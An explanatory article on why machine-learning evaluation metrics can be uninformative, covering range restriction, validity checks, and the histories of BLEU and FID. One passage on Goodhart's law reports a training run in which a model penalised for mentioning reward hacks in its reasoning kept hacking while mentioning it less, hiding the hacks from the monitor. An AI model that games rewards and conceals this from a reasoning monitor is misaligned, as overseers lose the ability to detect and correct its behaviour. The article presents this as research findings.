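# Detecting uninformative evaluation metrics in machine learning research

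## What makes a metric uninformative

In machine learning, programs learn to do tasks from data instead of from hand-written rules. Researchers compare these programs using evaluation metrics, which are procedures that turn a system's behaviour into a number, such as the share of exam questions it answers correctly or the overlap between its translation and a human translator's. A benchmark is a set of test items together with a metric. The target quantity is the property that the number stands for, such as translation quality, reasoning ability or resistance to attack. Researchers rely on scores because they can't measure these properties directly.

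*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for large language models, splits each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a popular mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, the share of final answers identical to the stored ones. Performance on word problems may not reflect multi-step reasoning in general, and an exact match may not reflect whether the model solved the problem.

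Researchers use scores to choose which methods to pursue. A laboratory with ten candidate methods might keep the two or three that score highest and build its next project on those. Reviewers and funders, who can rarely repeat the experiments, look at the same scores. A metric is useful for these decisions only if the higher-scoring system is usually better. A metric is uninformative if, over the range where people make these decisions, its score changes little when the quantity it is meant to measure changes, or changes mostly for other reasons.

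### A simple model of a score

Suppose that each system's score has three parts:

S = aT + bC + e

A simple model of a metric is S = aT + bC + e, where S is the score, T is the target quantity, and a is how strongly the score responds to the target. C is a confounding variable, a factor that moves the score independently of the target, such as the length of a system's answers, and b is its weight. The noise, e, is the variation that comes from using different test items or another random seed. Real scores are rarely this linear, and C stands in for many factors, but the model is enough to show where information is lost.

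The correlation between S and T is a natural measure of informativeness. If T, C and e vary independently of one another, it equals

r = aσ_T / √(a²σ_T² + b²σ_C² + σ_e²)

where each σ is a spread (a standard deviation) across the systems under comparison. An r of 1 means that the score orders systems exactly by the target quantity, and an r of 0 means that the score carries no information about it. A small a lowers r, and so does a large b or a lot of noise. But σ_T is in the formula too, and σ_T is a fact about the group of systems, which the designer of the metric does not control.

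Suppose that a = 1 and that the confounder and the noise together have a spread of 1. Across a mixed group of systems whose true quality also has a spread of 1, the correlation r is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If only the best few systems are compared, and their quality has a spread of 0.2, then even though the metric is unchanged, r drops to 0.2/√1.04, or about 0.20.

Correlations are hard to feel, so it helps to convert them into the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen systems is truly better. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, supplied the conversion for quantities that follow a joint normal distribution:

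P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula can be derived geometrically. If x is the difference in quality between the two systems, and both differences are in standard units, the difference in score can be written as rx + √(1 − r²)·y, where y is an independent standard normal variable. The point (x, y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The two differences are both positive across an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), and both negative across an equal angle on the opposite side. Dividing the sum of these angles by the full circle, 2π, gives the formula.

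| Spread of true quality | Correlation r | Higher scorer is truly better |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 53% |

A metric that picks the better of two systems 75% of the time across a whole field can do little better than chance (50%) among the leading systems, which are the ones researchers at the frontier choose between. The correlation between a metric and system quality weakens when the systems span a narrower range of quality, an effect statisticians call range restriction. As a result, a metric can pass a sound validation study on a wide variety of systems and still mislead the people who adopt it. The translation metric BLEU is a familiar example.

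Range restriction lowers r only if the spread of quality shrinks while the confounder and the noise keep theirs. If the best systems also resemble one another in C, and the test is long enough to shrink e in proportion, r recovers. The formula also assumes that C is independent of T, which is often false, since larger models tend to be better and may also write longer answers. A score with a = 0 that responds only to length would then correlate with quality across existing systems. Anyone who used it to choose between two models of the same size, or who trained a model to raise it, would quickly find that it does not measure quality. A high correlation in existing data is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and researchers need experiments that vary T and C separately.

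### Precise scores of the wrong thing

Reliability is the degree to which a metric returns the same numbers when it scores the same systems again. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the target phenomenon. In the score model, reliability requires only that e be small, while validity also requires that bC be small relative to aT.

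The worked example shows that a metric can be highly reliable yet correlate only weakly with the target. Among the best few systems, the confounder C has variance 0.96, while noise e and true quality each have variance 0.04. Of the total variance of 1.04, 1.00 repeats on every rerun, which gives a reliability of 0.96. Most fields would call that excellent. Adding test items reduces e but not C, so even eliminating the noise raises the correlation with the target only from 0.196 to 0.200. Error bars shrink and rankings stay stable from run to run, but the higher scorer is still the better system only 56% of the time.

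A metric can be uninformative because it lacks what psychologists call discriminant validity, the requirement that a measure should not capture constructs other than its own. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives the example of the UK Department for Work and Pensions, which wanted an algorithm to flag fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish, so the department used inaccurate claims as a proxy, and those include honest mistakes. Evaluating the algorithm against the same proxy cannot reveal the problem, because an algorithm that is excellent at predicting honest mistakes will score well.

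### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, is pessimistic about how common this is. In *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*, Wentworth (2022) traces the lesson to a data science job at a startup that wanted more visitors to complete its sign-up pages. The team ran A/B tests, which show different visitors different versions of a page, and occasionally found a change that moved the click-through rate by about 10%. Wentworth then went through the server logs to explain an oddity in the daily figures, and found that the server took seconds to respond during traffic spikes, which came several times a day. A delay of 300 milliseconds cut click-through by 30%, and delays of seconds cut it by more than 80%. Wentworth warns in a footnote that these numbers are invented, and remembers only that latency had by far the largest effect.

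Latency also explained some of the biggest earlier findings. For example, swapping two screens put an extra screen before the slow one, which hid the delay better, but the team had thought the result showed which content visitors preferred. In the score model, T was the page's appeal, C was latency, and b was much larger than a. The noise estimate was also wrong. A slow spell affects many visitors at once, so their clicks were not independent, but the team had used significance tests that assumed independence and had mistaken chance fluctuations for effects.

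Wentworth generalises the story into a "First Law of Experiment Design", which is that most experiments measure something other than what their designers intended. Wentworth adds the corollary that experimenters who understand a situation well enough to measure only what they intend can usually predict the result, so they learn nothing from it. As a remedy, Wentworth proposes a second law, that someone who measures enough different things may work out what the experiment is really measuring.

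The first law rests on one person's recollection of past experiments, not a count. Bean and colleagues come closer to a count. Of the benchmark papers they reviewed, 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 21.1% of the benchmarks, models had to answer in a specific output format, which can itself be difficult and is a plausible C. These figures show how seldom researchers check their benchmarks, but they don't give the failure rate, because a benchmark with no published evidence of validity may still be valid. The corollary seems too strong, because a postal clerk can know that a scale measures weight without knowing what the next parcel weighs.

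One reader of the post objected to the second law that the more variables a researcher measures, the more of them will correlate by luck. That objection is fair against trawling through data, but it has less force when each extra measurement addresses a particular rival explanation. Wentworth borrows an example from the physicist Richard Feynman, in which an experimenter tried to train rats to enter the third door along from wherever they started. The rats instead went to the door where the food had been the time before. They still found it after he painted the doors alike, then used chemicals to change the smells, then covered the corridor so that they could not see the lights. They failed only when he set the corridor in sand, because they had been going by the sound of the floor.

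### Checks that separate the target from everything else

The experimenter removed one possible source of success at a time and checked whether the success survived. Coston describes the same logic in medicine and economics. Trials give some patients a placebo because any "effect" of an inert pill must come from something other than the drug. Similarly, economists look for a law's effects in the years before its enactment, because any they find must come from something other than the law. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls the general principle severe testing, meaning that a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would probably have exposed any flaw. Several checks apply this principle to metrics.

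A no-skill baseline is a system that cannot have the ability being measured, because it answers at random, gives a constant answer or does nothing. Its score shows how well a system can do on the metric without that ability. If 95% of the scans in a medical test set are healthy, a program that always answers "healthy" has an accuracy of 95%, so a trained model with 96% accuracy is only one percentage point above the baseline.

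A blind baseline may be highly capable but lacks the one input the task supposedly requires. In a reading comprehension test, it would be a model that receives the questions without the passage. If it scores well, then it is possible to do well on the test without reading the passage.

In a randomisation test, researchers remove what should determine the score, for example by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers, and check whether the score drops sharply. This sets T to zero but leaves much of C in place, so if the score barely changes, it must have come mostly from C.

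In a positive control, researchers take a case they know to be good, or one they have made worse by a set amount, and check that the metric ranks it correctly. This tests for a small *a*, whereas the other checks test for a large *b*. It is needed because a metric that ignores real differences can pass every test for unearned points and still be useless.

Meta-evaluation means evaluating the metric itself, usually by comparing its scores with a more trusted standard such as human judgement. It is the most direct way to estimate r, but as in the table above, the estimate holds only for the range of systems compared. An audit of a metric before a field adopts it would combine several of these checks.

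### Two other ways to lose a metric

Some metrics work well until people optimise for them. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains an example. The target quantity was how often a language model used reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn the training reward without doing the task properly. One way to detect them is to read the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Google analysed a small training run, unconnected to any production model, in which the penalty for reward hacks was also applied to that written reasoning.

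In a passage of the report quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61% over the course of training, while features of the solutions that go with hacking rose by 26%. Anyone who counted only the terms would have seen a great improvement while the problem got worse. The written reasoning had been a fairly good metric at the start, when it mentioned almost nine in ten hacks, but the share it left out rose from 11.2% to 36.4% by the end. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, so the penalty is the likely cause. However, this is one small run, and "features that go with hacking" is itself a proxy.

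Other metrics become uninformative over time. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024, after expert engineers had screened 1,699 candidates. Each problem comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and a model solves it if its code change passes tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI says the benchmark was a strong signal of progress at first. The best score then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, and OpenAI investigated the problems that models still failed to solve.

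OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. Some tests, for example, required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%. But every frontier model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the problem statement, for some tasks. This prior exposure confounded the scores, and OpenAI stopped reporting them. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, still carries an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems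 were faulty, along with the present label, "Flawed". Many of the bad tests had been there since 2024, but they did less harm while the best models were still failing many sound problems.

A metric that fails through Goodhart's law or wear was informative at first, so its early results are still usable. Early SWE-bench Verified results, for example, told researchers something about coding ability. A laboratory can also remedy these failures by reducing the pressure to optimize the metric or by writing new problems that no model has seen. Neither remedy helps with a metric that never tracked its target over the range where researchers used it. New test items reproduce the same confounder, and the score mostly measures something else even when nobody tries to game it. Researchers also see no decline that might warn them, because the metric had no earlier good period. When someone finally runs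 the right check, it casts doubt on every close comparison made since the metric was adopted. The histories that follow, from BLEU onwards, mainly concern metrics with this fault.

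## BLEU: agreement with human judges that fails between similar systems

BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) is a metric for machine translation that Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM proposed in 2002. It is called an understudy because the score stands in for a bilingual judge. A program computes the score by counting the words and short phrases that a system's output shares with a reference, a professional translation of the same text. BLEU is meant to measure translation quality, which researchers usually divide into adequacy (how much of the source's meaning the translation conveys) and fluency (how natural it sounds). According to Papineni (2002), single-word matches account for adequacy and longer matches account for fluency.

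### How the score works

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. For each n from one to four, BLEU computes a precision pₙ, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. BLEU clips the count, so each distinct n-gram is counted at most as often as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, the output "the the the the" would have a single-word precision of 4/4 against any reference containing "the". If the reference contains "the" twice, clipping reduces this to 2/4.

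Precision alone would favour systems that output only the few words they were sure of, so BLEU includes a brevity penalty, BP. If c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference, then

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The second factor is the geometric mean of the four precisions, so if any of them is zero, the BLEU score is zero. BLEU ranges from 0 to 1, and researchers usually multiply it by 100 and call the units BLEU points.

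Suppose the reference is "The minister said on Monday that the new law will not raise taxes". One system produces "The new law will mean no tax rises, the minister announced on Monday", which is a good translation. Another produces "The minister said on Monday that the new law will raise taxes", which is fluent but says the opposite. The scores below ignore capitals and punctuation.

| | Good paraphrase | Reversed meaning |
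|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 8/13 | 12/12 |
| Two-word runs matched | 5/12 | 10/11 |
| Three-word runs matched | 2/11 | 8/10 |
| Four-word runs matched | 1/10 | 7/9 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.92 |
| BLEU | 0.26 | 0.80 |

The paraphrase gets no credit for "tax" because the reference has "taxes", or for "announced" because the reference has "said". The other output lacks only the word "not", and BLEU gives that word no more weight than any other. Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, tested three metrics on errors of this kind by comparing meaningless translations with readable ones that distorted the sentiment of the original. They concluded that the metrics need tuning before they can reliably detect such errors.

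*Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) points out that a reference is only one possible translation, so a metric that compares outputs with it can confuse quality with likeness to one person's wording. That likeness is the confounder C in the previous section's score model. To guard against it, BLEU's designers meant researchers to use several references and to score whole documents, where the accidents of single sentences partly average out. But Way (2018) observes in *Quality expectations of machine translation* that most tests have only one reference and that developers often score single sentences. BLEU also doesn't use the source text.

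Longer documents reduce the noise but not C. Whether one system's wording is consistently closer to the reference than another's is an empirical question whose answer depends on which systems researchers compare.

### The 2002 validation and the 2006 counterexamples

Papineni and colleagues validated BLEU against human judges. Its ranking of five Chinese-to-English systems correlated with the judges' ranking, and it could tell human translations from machine translations. They called the metric "cheap, fast, and good" and reported tests across the spectrum of translation quality. A metric can match human rankings most easily when quality varies this widely, because correlations tend to weaken as the range of quality narrows, an effect called range restriction.

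Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, showed how many bad translations BLEU fails to penalize. One of their examples is a machine translation of 18 words and punctuation marks, in which 10 of the 17 neighbouring pairs match a reference. Cutting the sentence at the seven pairs that don't match gives eight pieces, and rearranging them loses no matches. There are 8! = 40,320 possible orders. One of them begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm" and gets the same score as the original. For some sentences in the same test set, the number of orderings exceeds 10⁷³.

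Outputs of very different quality can share a BLEU score, so real translation systems of very different quality might too. Callison-Burch and colleagues found two cases where this happened. They call the argument from shuffled output theoretical, and nobody builds a translation system that shuffles its output. They also note that fewer orderings leave the score unchanged as translations approach the reference.

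In a 2005 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), judges rated seven Arabic-to-English translation entries. The entry that the judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. It translated one sentence to say that an Iranian official "will not attend" a conference, where the reference had "would boycott". The entry ranked second on BLEU matched slightly more single words in that sentence but did not convey the boycott at all. BLEU accounted for 14% of the variance in the judges' adequacy ratings across the seven entries, and for 87% when the judges' top-ranked entry was excluded.

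English speakers who knew no Arabic had produced that favourite by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six entries were statistical systems, which learn to translate phrases from large collections of translated text. All six had learned from the same collection, and most were tuned to raise BLEU.

For the other case, Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules, with a statistical system. They trained statistical systems on different amounts of French–English text and picked one, trained on 1/64 of the data, whose BLEU score was just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that Systran was far better than its BLEU score implied. This is stronger evidence than the NIST result because the experimenters chose the statistical system to match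 Systran's score, and no human edited the output.

Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU is suitable for comparing systems with similar designs, or versions of one system. In the score model, systems with similar designs have similar values of C, so C confounds the comparison less. However, versions of one system are usually also close in quality, which causes range restriction. Later studies had to measure which of these two effects was larger.

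### Reiter's review

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) reports 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluation, found in 34 papers through a systematic search. Reiter borrowed the method from medicine, where researchers often measure a stand-in such as viral load instead of how long patients live, and must show that the stand-in predicts the real outcome. Reiter classed a correlation as high if it was at least 0.85, medium if it was at least 0.70 and low otherwise, following a German health institute's criteria.

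Most correlations between BLEU and human judgments were medium or high when researchers compared whole translation systems. They were poor for individual texts and for systems that generate text from data instead of translating.

The correlations also varied widely between near-identical studies. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared metrics with human judgement every year since 2007. For news translated from German to English, BLEU's correlation with the judges' rankings was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. From English to German, it was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013 and 0.22 in 2014. WMT changed its correlation formula in 2014, so that year's figure is not strictly comparable. The earlier swings probably occurred because strong rule-based systems, which tend to get low BLEU scores, took part in the early years and later dropped out or fell behind.

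Only one of the papers compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the output, and all its correlations were low or negative. None of the papers measured the effect on real users. Reiter accepted BLEU as a tool for weeding out bad ideas during development, as its designers had described it, but not as the main evidence in a scientific paper.

### How one bad system can validate a metric

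In 2019, the organisers of the WMT metrics task found that the leading metrics had correlations with human scores as high as 0.9 across all systems for a language pair. But for 7 of the 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as the organisers narrowed the comparison to the best systems, and it reached zero or below for the best four.

*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) tested whether metrics had stopped working on good translations, as they appeared to have done. It measured correlation with human judgments in a sliding window of four or eight systems, from the worst to the best, which kept the sample size fixed. For German to English, BLEU's correlation was 1 among the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 among the top four, so swapping one system reversed the result. Correlations varied widely at every level of quality, with no consistent trend. Mathur and colleagues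 concluded that the correlation is unreliable for any small group of systems of similar quality, good or bad. With typically 10 to 15 systems per language pair, they thought there was too little data to show whether metrics get worse as systems improve.

They considered outliers a more serious problem. Suppose that a metric is worthless, so that across n systems its score has no correlation with quality. Now add one terrible system that lies d standard deviations below the others' average on both scales. The correlation over all n + 1 systems becomes

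r = d² / (n + 1 + d²)

With ten ordinary systems, r is 0.69 when d = 5 and 0.90 when d = 10. The latter correlation would look excellent in a paper, but it is only evidence that the metric can detect a terrible system.

Mathur and colleagues identified outlier systems by measuring how far each system's human score lay from the median. They divided this distance by the median absolute deviation (the median of these distances, multiplied by 1.483 to put it on the scale of a standard deviation) and removed any system for which the result exceeded 2.5. The mean and standard deviation would have worked less well because an outlier distorts both. They used only the human scores because a system that looks odd when human and metric scores are plotted together may be one that the metric scored wrongly, and removing it would hide the error.

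The table shows some of the correlations before and after removal. ESIM is a neural network that compares the output with the reference. YiSi-2 compares the output with the source text instead of a reference.

| Language pair | Systems | BLEU | ESIM | YiSi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22 → 20 | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.99 → 0.93 | 0.92 → −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | 11 → 9 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.98 → 0.90 | 0.34 → 0.69 |
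| German–Czech | 11 → 10 | 0.87 → 0.74 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.61 → 0.12 |
| Lithuanian–English | 11 → 10 | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.44 → 0.35 |
| Gujarati–English | 11 → 10 | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.88 → 0.99 | −0.57 → 0.82 |

YiSi-2 for English–German is a real example of the worthless metric in the formula, since its correlation of 0.92 came entirely from two bad systems out of 22. BLEU was still informative without the outliers, but much less than it had seemed. By Dunlap's conversion, a correlation of 0.81 means that the system with the higher score is the better one about 80% of the time, and 0.58 means about 70%. The outliers had also hidden the difference between metrics. With all 22 English–German systems included, BLEU looked almost as good as ESIM.

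Removing outliers does not always lower a correlation. For Gujarati–English, most metrics scored a bad system too high, so removing that system hid a real error. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the correlation computed without outliers.

### Choosing between two systems

Most researchers want to know whether a new system beats an old one, so Mathur and colleagues also examined 1,362 pairs of systems from WMT 2019. For each pair, they checked whether BLEU found a statistically significant difference and whether the human judges did.

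BLEU missed many real differences and produced many false alarms. The judges preferred one system in about half of the pairs with no significant difference in BLEU. When the BLEU difference was significant but less than 3 points, the judges saw no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. Even at 3 to 5 points, they rated about a quarter of the pairs as similar in quality. Most papers at the time reported gains of 1 or 2 points. Some of the false alarms may have been real improvements too small for the human evaluation to confirm, so the true false alarm rate is probably somewhat lower.

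A journal would have to require a larger gain than almost any paper reports to accept only real improvements, and would have to accept nearly everything to avoid rejecting good ideas. Checking one metric against another helps less than it might seem, because all five metrics in the comparison shared over half of each metric's errors.

*To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021), a much larger study from Microsoft, used 2.3 million human ratings of sentences from 4,380 systems. The raters were bilingual and saw the source text but not the reference, so they had no reason to favour the reference's wording. The study compared BLEU with several alternatives by pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as the human ratings. The alternatives included chrF, which matches runs of characters instead of words, and COMET, a neural network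 trained on human ratings.

| Pairs of systems | Number | BLEU | chrF | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,344 | 74.6% | 75.6% | 83.4% |
| Significant human difference (p < 0.05) | 1,717 | 88.2% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Clear human difference (p < 0.001) | 1,176 | 94.6% | 96.2% | 99.2% |
| Modest human difference (p from 0.001 to 0.05) | 541 | 74.3% | 75.0% | 90.6% |

BLEU usually agrees with human judges when they rate one system clearly above another, but anyone reading a few pages of output might have noticed many of those differences. When the difference in human ratings is modest, BLEU scores the worse system higher about a quarter of the time. COMET makes fewer than half as many errors on these pairs, so the systems' similarity does not fully explain BLEU's errors. In 203 pairs with significant differences in human ratings, BLEU scored the lower-rated system higher. The median BLEU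 gap in those pairs was 1.3 points, which researchers had long treated as a dependable gain.

Significance tests on BLEU scores help only partly. When Kocmi and colleagues ignored every pair whose BLEU difference was not significant, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 83.4%, but the judges could tell apart 27.4% of the ignored pairs. A significance test accounts for the noise e but not for bC.

The study also points to a risk in validating a metric on systems that were selected using it. Microsoft's developers had used BLEU to decide which new models to send to human judges. In comparisons between old and new versions of their own systems, BLEU agreed with the judges on 99.4% of the significant differences, more than any other metric. In comparisons with outside companies' systems, which had not been selected using BLEU, it agreed on 90.7%, while COMET agreed on 98.4%. The likely reason is that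 models with a lower BLEU score never reached the judges, so any errors BLEU made in ranking them went undetected. Kocmi and colleagues admit that this evidence is indirect, since the preselected pairs may simply have been easy for every metric. Proof would require people to rate the rejected models. Callison-Burch and colleagues had already suggested in 2006 revisiting work on word meanings and syntax, which had failed to raise BLEU scores.

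### Sentinel metrics: testing the test

Neural metrics now lead the WMT rankings, but it is hard to inspect how they produce their scores. The evidence for them comes from meta-evaluation, and a flawed meta-evaluation can favour the wrong metric. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) introduces sentinel metrics to check for such flaws.

A sentinel is a blind baseline, a neural network trained on human quality scores whose input is only the source text, only the reference or only the candidate translation. Sentinels test the meta-evaluation, the procedure that ranks metrics. The candidate-only sentinel will score any English sentence without the source text. In a demonstration from Sapienza NLP's *MT Sentinel Metrics*, "There's no place like home" gets 0.54 and a line about no longer being in Kansas gets 0.30. If a sentinel ranks high,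 the meta-evaluation must be rewarding something other than comparing a translation with its source.

Perrella and colleagues found that the WMT procedure favoured metrics trained to imitate human scores and metrics that produce continuous scores rather than a few fixed values. They were also concerned that the best neural metrics may rely on spurious correlations in their training data.

WMT included the three sentinels in its 2024 metrics task. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, then compared four ways of ranking 26 metrics on English–German translations of individual segments, usually sentences. The human scores came from annotators who marked each error and its severity. The four measures are:

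- Segment-wise Pearson, which correlates metric and human scores across the translations of one segment, then averages over segments.
- Global Pearson, which pools every translation of every segment into a single correlation.
- Pairwise accuracy with ties, which is the share of pairs of translations of the same segment that the metric orders, or ties, as the humans do.
- Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), their own proposal, which takes the differences in score between translations of the same segment, pools them over all segments, and correlates the metric's differences with the humans'.

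| Rank out of 26 | Segment-wise Pearson | Global Pearson | Pairwise accuracy with ties | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET (a leading neural metric) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Candidate-only sentinel | 11 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Source-only sentinel | 25 | 13 | 25 | 25 |
| Reference-only sentinel | 25 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| BLEU | 22 | 22 | 23 | 23 |

The source-only sentinel gives every translation of a segment the same score, so it cannot show which of two translations is better. Global Pearson still ranks it 13th, in the middle of the field and well above BLEU. Some segments are harder to translate than others, and a network that detects the hard ones can predict low human scores without using any translation. The other three measures, which compare only translations of the same segment, rank this sentinel at the bottom.

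The candidate-only sentinel is harder to interpret. It isn't a no-skill baseline, because it presumably detects clumsy writing and fluency is part of quality. But its sixth place, ahead of established metrics such as COMET-22, is suspicious because it has no way to check whether a translation is accurate. Dilanni and Deutsch trace this ranking to pairwise accuracy, which counts every reversed pair equally, however small the difference. A metric can therefore gain many points from minor errors that annotators barely penalised. PDP, which gives more weight to large differences, ranks the sentinel 16th.

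They also ran a positive control, using two extra rounds of human annotation that WMT had for a set of 2023 translations. These rounds should predict the original human scores better than any program. PDP ranked them first and second for English–German, while pairwise accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth. However, PDP is sensitive to a single extreme score, like other Pearson correlations.

BLEU ranks near the bottom on all four measures, and below the candidate-only sentinel on each. This is a harsh test for BLEU, because its designers never meant it to score single sentences. But the results do show how far the neural metrics have moved ahead of it on that task.

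Even with a good formula, a metric's measured agreement with human judges depends on which systems are compared. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) examined WMT data from 2023 and 2024 and found that in 26–33% of system pairs, one system was more adequate and the other more fluent, so a metric could not agree with both orderings. On average, systems' adequacy scores had three times the variance of their fluency scores, so adequacy dominated the overall human ranking, and metrics that track adequacy ranked higher. Part of that imbalance came from the selection of systems, so a different set could have favoured different metrics even if annotators had applied the same standards.

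### The case for BLEU

None of these studies found BLEU uninformative. It was 94.6% accurate on clear differences, so researchers could use it to detect progress when systems were improving by large steps. That was much of what its designers had promised, and human evaluation was too slow and expensive to repeat after every change to a system. BLEU needs no training data, only a reference translation, and it works in any language. It's also easy to see why a BLEU score changed, which is not true of COMET. Neural metrics like COMET can inherit biases from their training data, or favour a translation system built on the same underlying network. For such reasons, Kocmi and colleagues recommend reporting a string-matching metric alongside a neural one.

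They recommend chrF for that purpose. It has nearly all of BLEU's practical advantages, and when Kocmi and colleagues pooled past WMT results, they found no year in which BLEU had agreed with human judges better than chrF. These advantages therefore justified BLEU's adoption in 2002 better than its continued dominance after chrF appeared in 2015. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) documented that dominance across 769 papers. BLEU was also less reproducible before a standard implementation, sacreBLEU, appeared in 2018, because scores varied with details such as how a program split text into words.

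A weak metric can still reduce the number of human ratings needed to compare two systems. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, combine a metric's scores on a large set of segments with human ratings on a small subset. The human ratings correct the metric's bias, and the metric reduces the noise from having few ratings. If the metric is useless, its best weight is zero, and the estimate uses only the human ratings. When the unrated segments greatly outnumber the rated ones, the fraction of human work saved is about r², where r is the correlation between the metric's and the humans' score differences for the two systems.

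The PDP correlations from WMT 2024 give a rough idea of how much annotation each metric would save, though they pool many pairs of systems. BLEU's correlation was 0.15, which would save about 2%, and XCOMET's was 0.44, which would save about 20%.

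## FID: image quality measured through an object classifier

BLEU compares each translation with a reference for the same text. A program that generates new pictures of faces or dogs has no reference for each picture, so researchers compare a set of its pictures with a set of real photographs. They usually use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. FID is meant to measure both fidelity (how realistic the images look) and diversity (how much of the variety in the real photographs they cover), and lower scores are better.

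### How the score works

A program first passes both sets of images through Inception-v3, a neural network that learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled images. It ignores the network's final answer and keeps the 2,048 numbers, called features, that the network computes just before it. The program then fits a Gaussian, or multidimensional bell curve, to each set of features and computes the distance between the two curves. If μ_r and Σ_r are the mean and covariance of the real features, and μ_g and Σ_g are those of the generated ones, then

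FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term compares the average features, and the second compares how the features vary, separately and together. With a single feature, the formula reduces to

FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

Suppose this feature follows a bell curve across the real photographs, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A generator whose images have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 gets an FID of 1² + 1² = 2. Another generator produces images with a value of 3 half the time and 7 the other half. Its mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 2, so it gets a perfect FID of 0, even though it never produces the values near 5 that are most common in real photographs.

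Heusel and colleagues supported the metric with a positive control. *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* (2020) recounts that they damaged images by increasing amounts and found that FID rose consistently, in line with human judgement. This showed that FID responds to crude damage such as blur, but researchers went on to use it to rank generators whose faults are much subtler.

### Features made for 1,000 classes

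In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) added one image at a time to a set of 49,999 and measured how strongly FID depended on each region of the added image. In generated portraits, the most influential regions were usually outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so Inception assigns portraits to classes such as "seat belt", "bow tie" and "mortarboard", and the influential regions were where those objects would be. In pictures of cats, the influential regions matched the subject better, because ImageNet has several cat classes.

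A face generator might therefore lower its FID by including seat belts in the right proportion of images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this without altering the generator, StyleGAN2. They first selected images so that the number in each of Inception's classes matched that in the real photographs, which lowered FID by about 10% on five datasets. They then generated 250,000 candidate images, weighted them to minimise FID, and drew 50,000 using the weights as probabilities. For faces, FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78. The images with the largest weights had visible faults about as often as those with the smallest, even though a drop of that size would normally count as a breakthrough.

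As a check, they recomputed the distance for the same face images with other feature networks.

| Feature network | What it learned to do | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Classify ImageNet | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Classify ImageNet | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37.0% |
| SwAV | Group images without labels | 1.42 | 1.24 | −12.7% |
| CLIP | Match images to captions | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4.3% |

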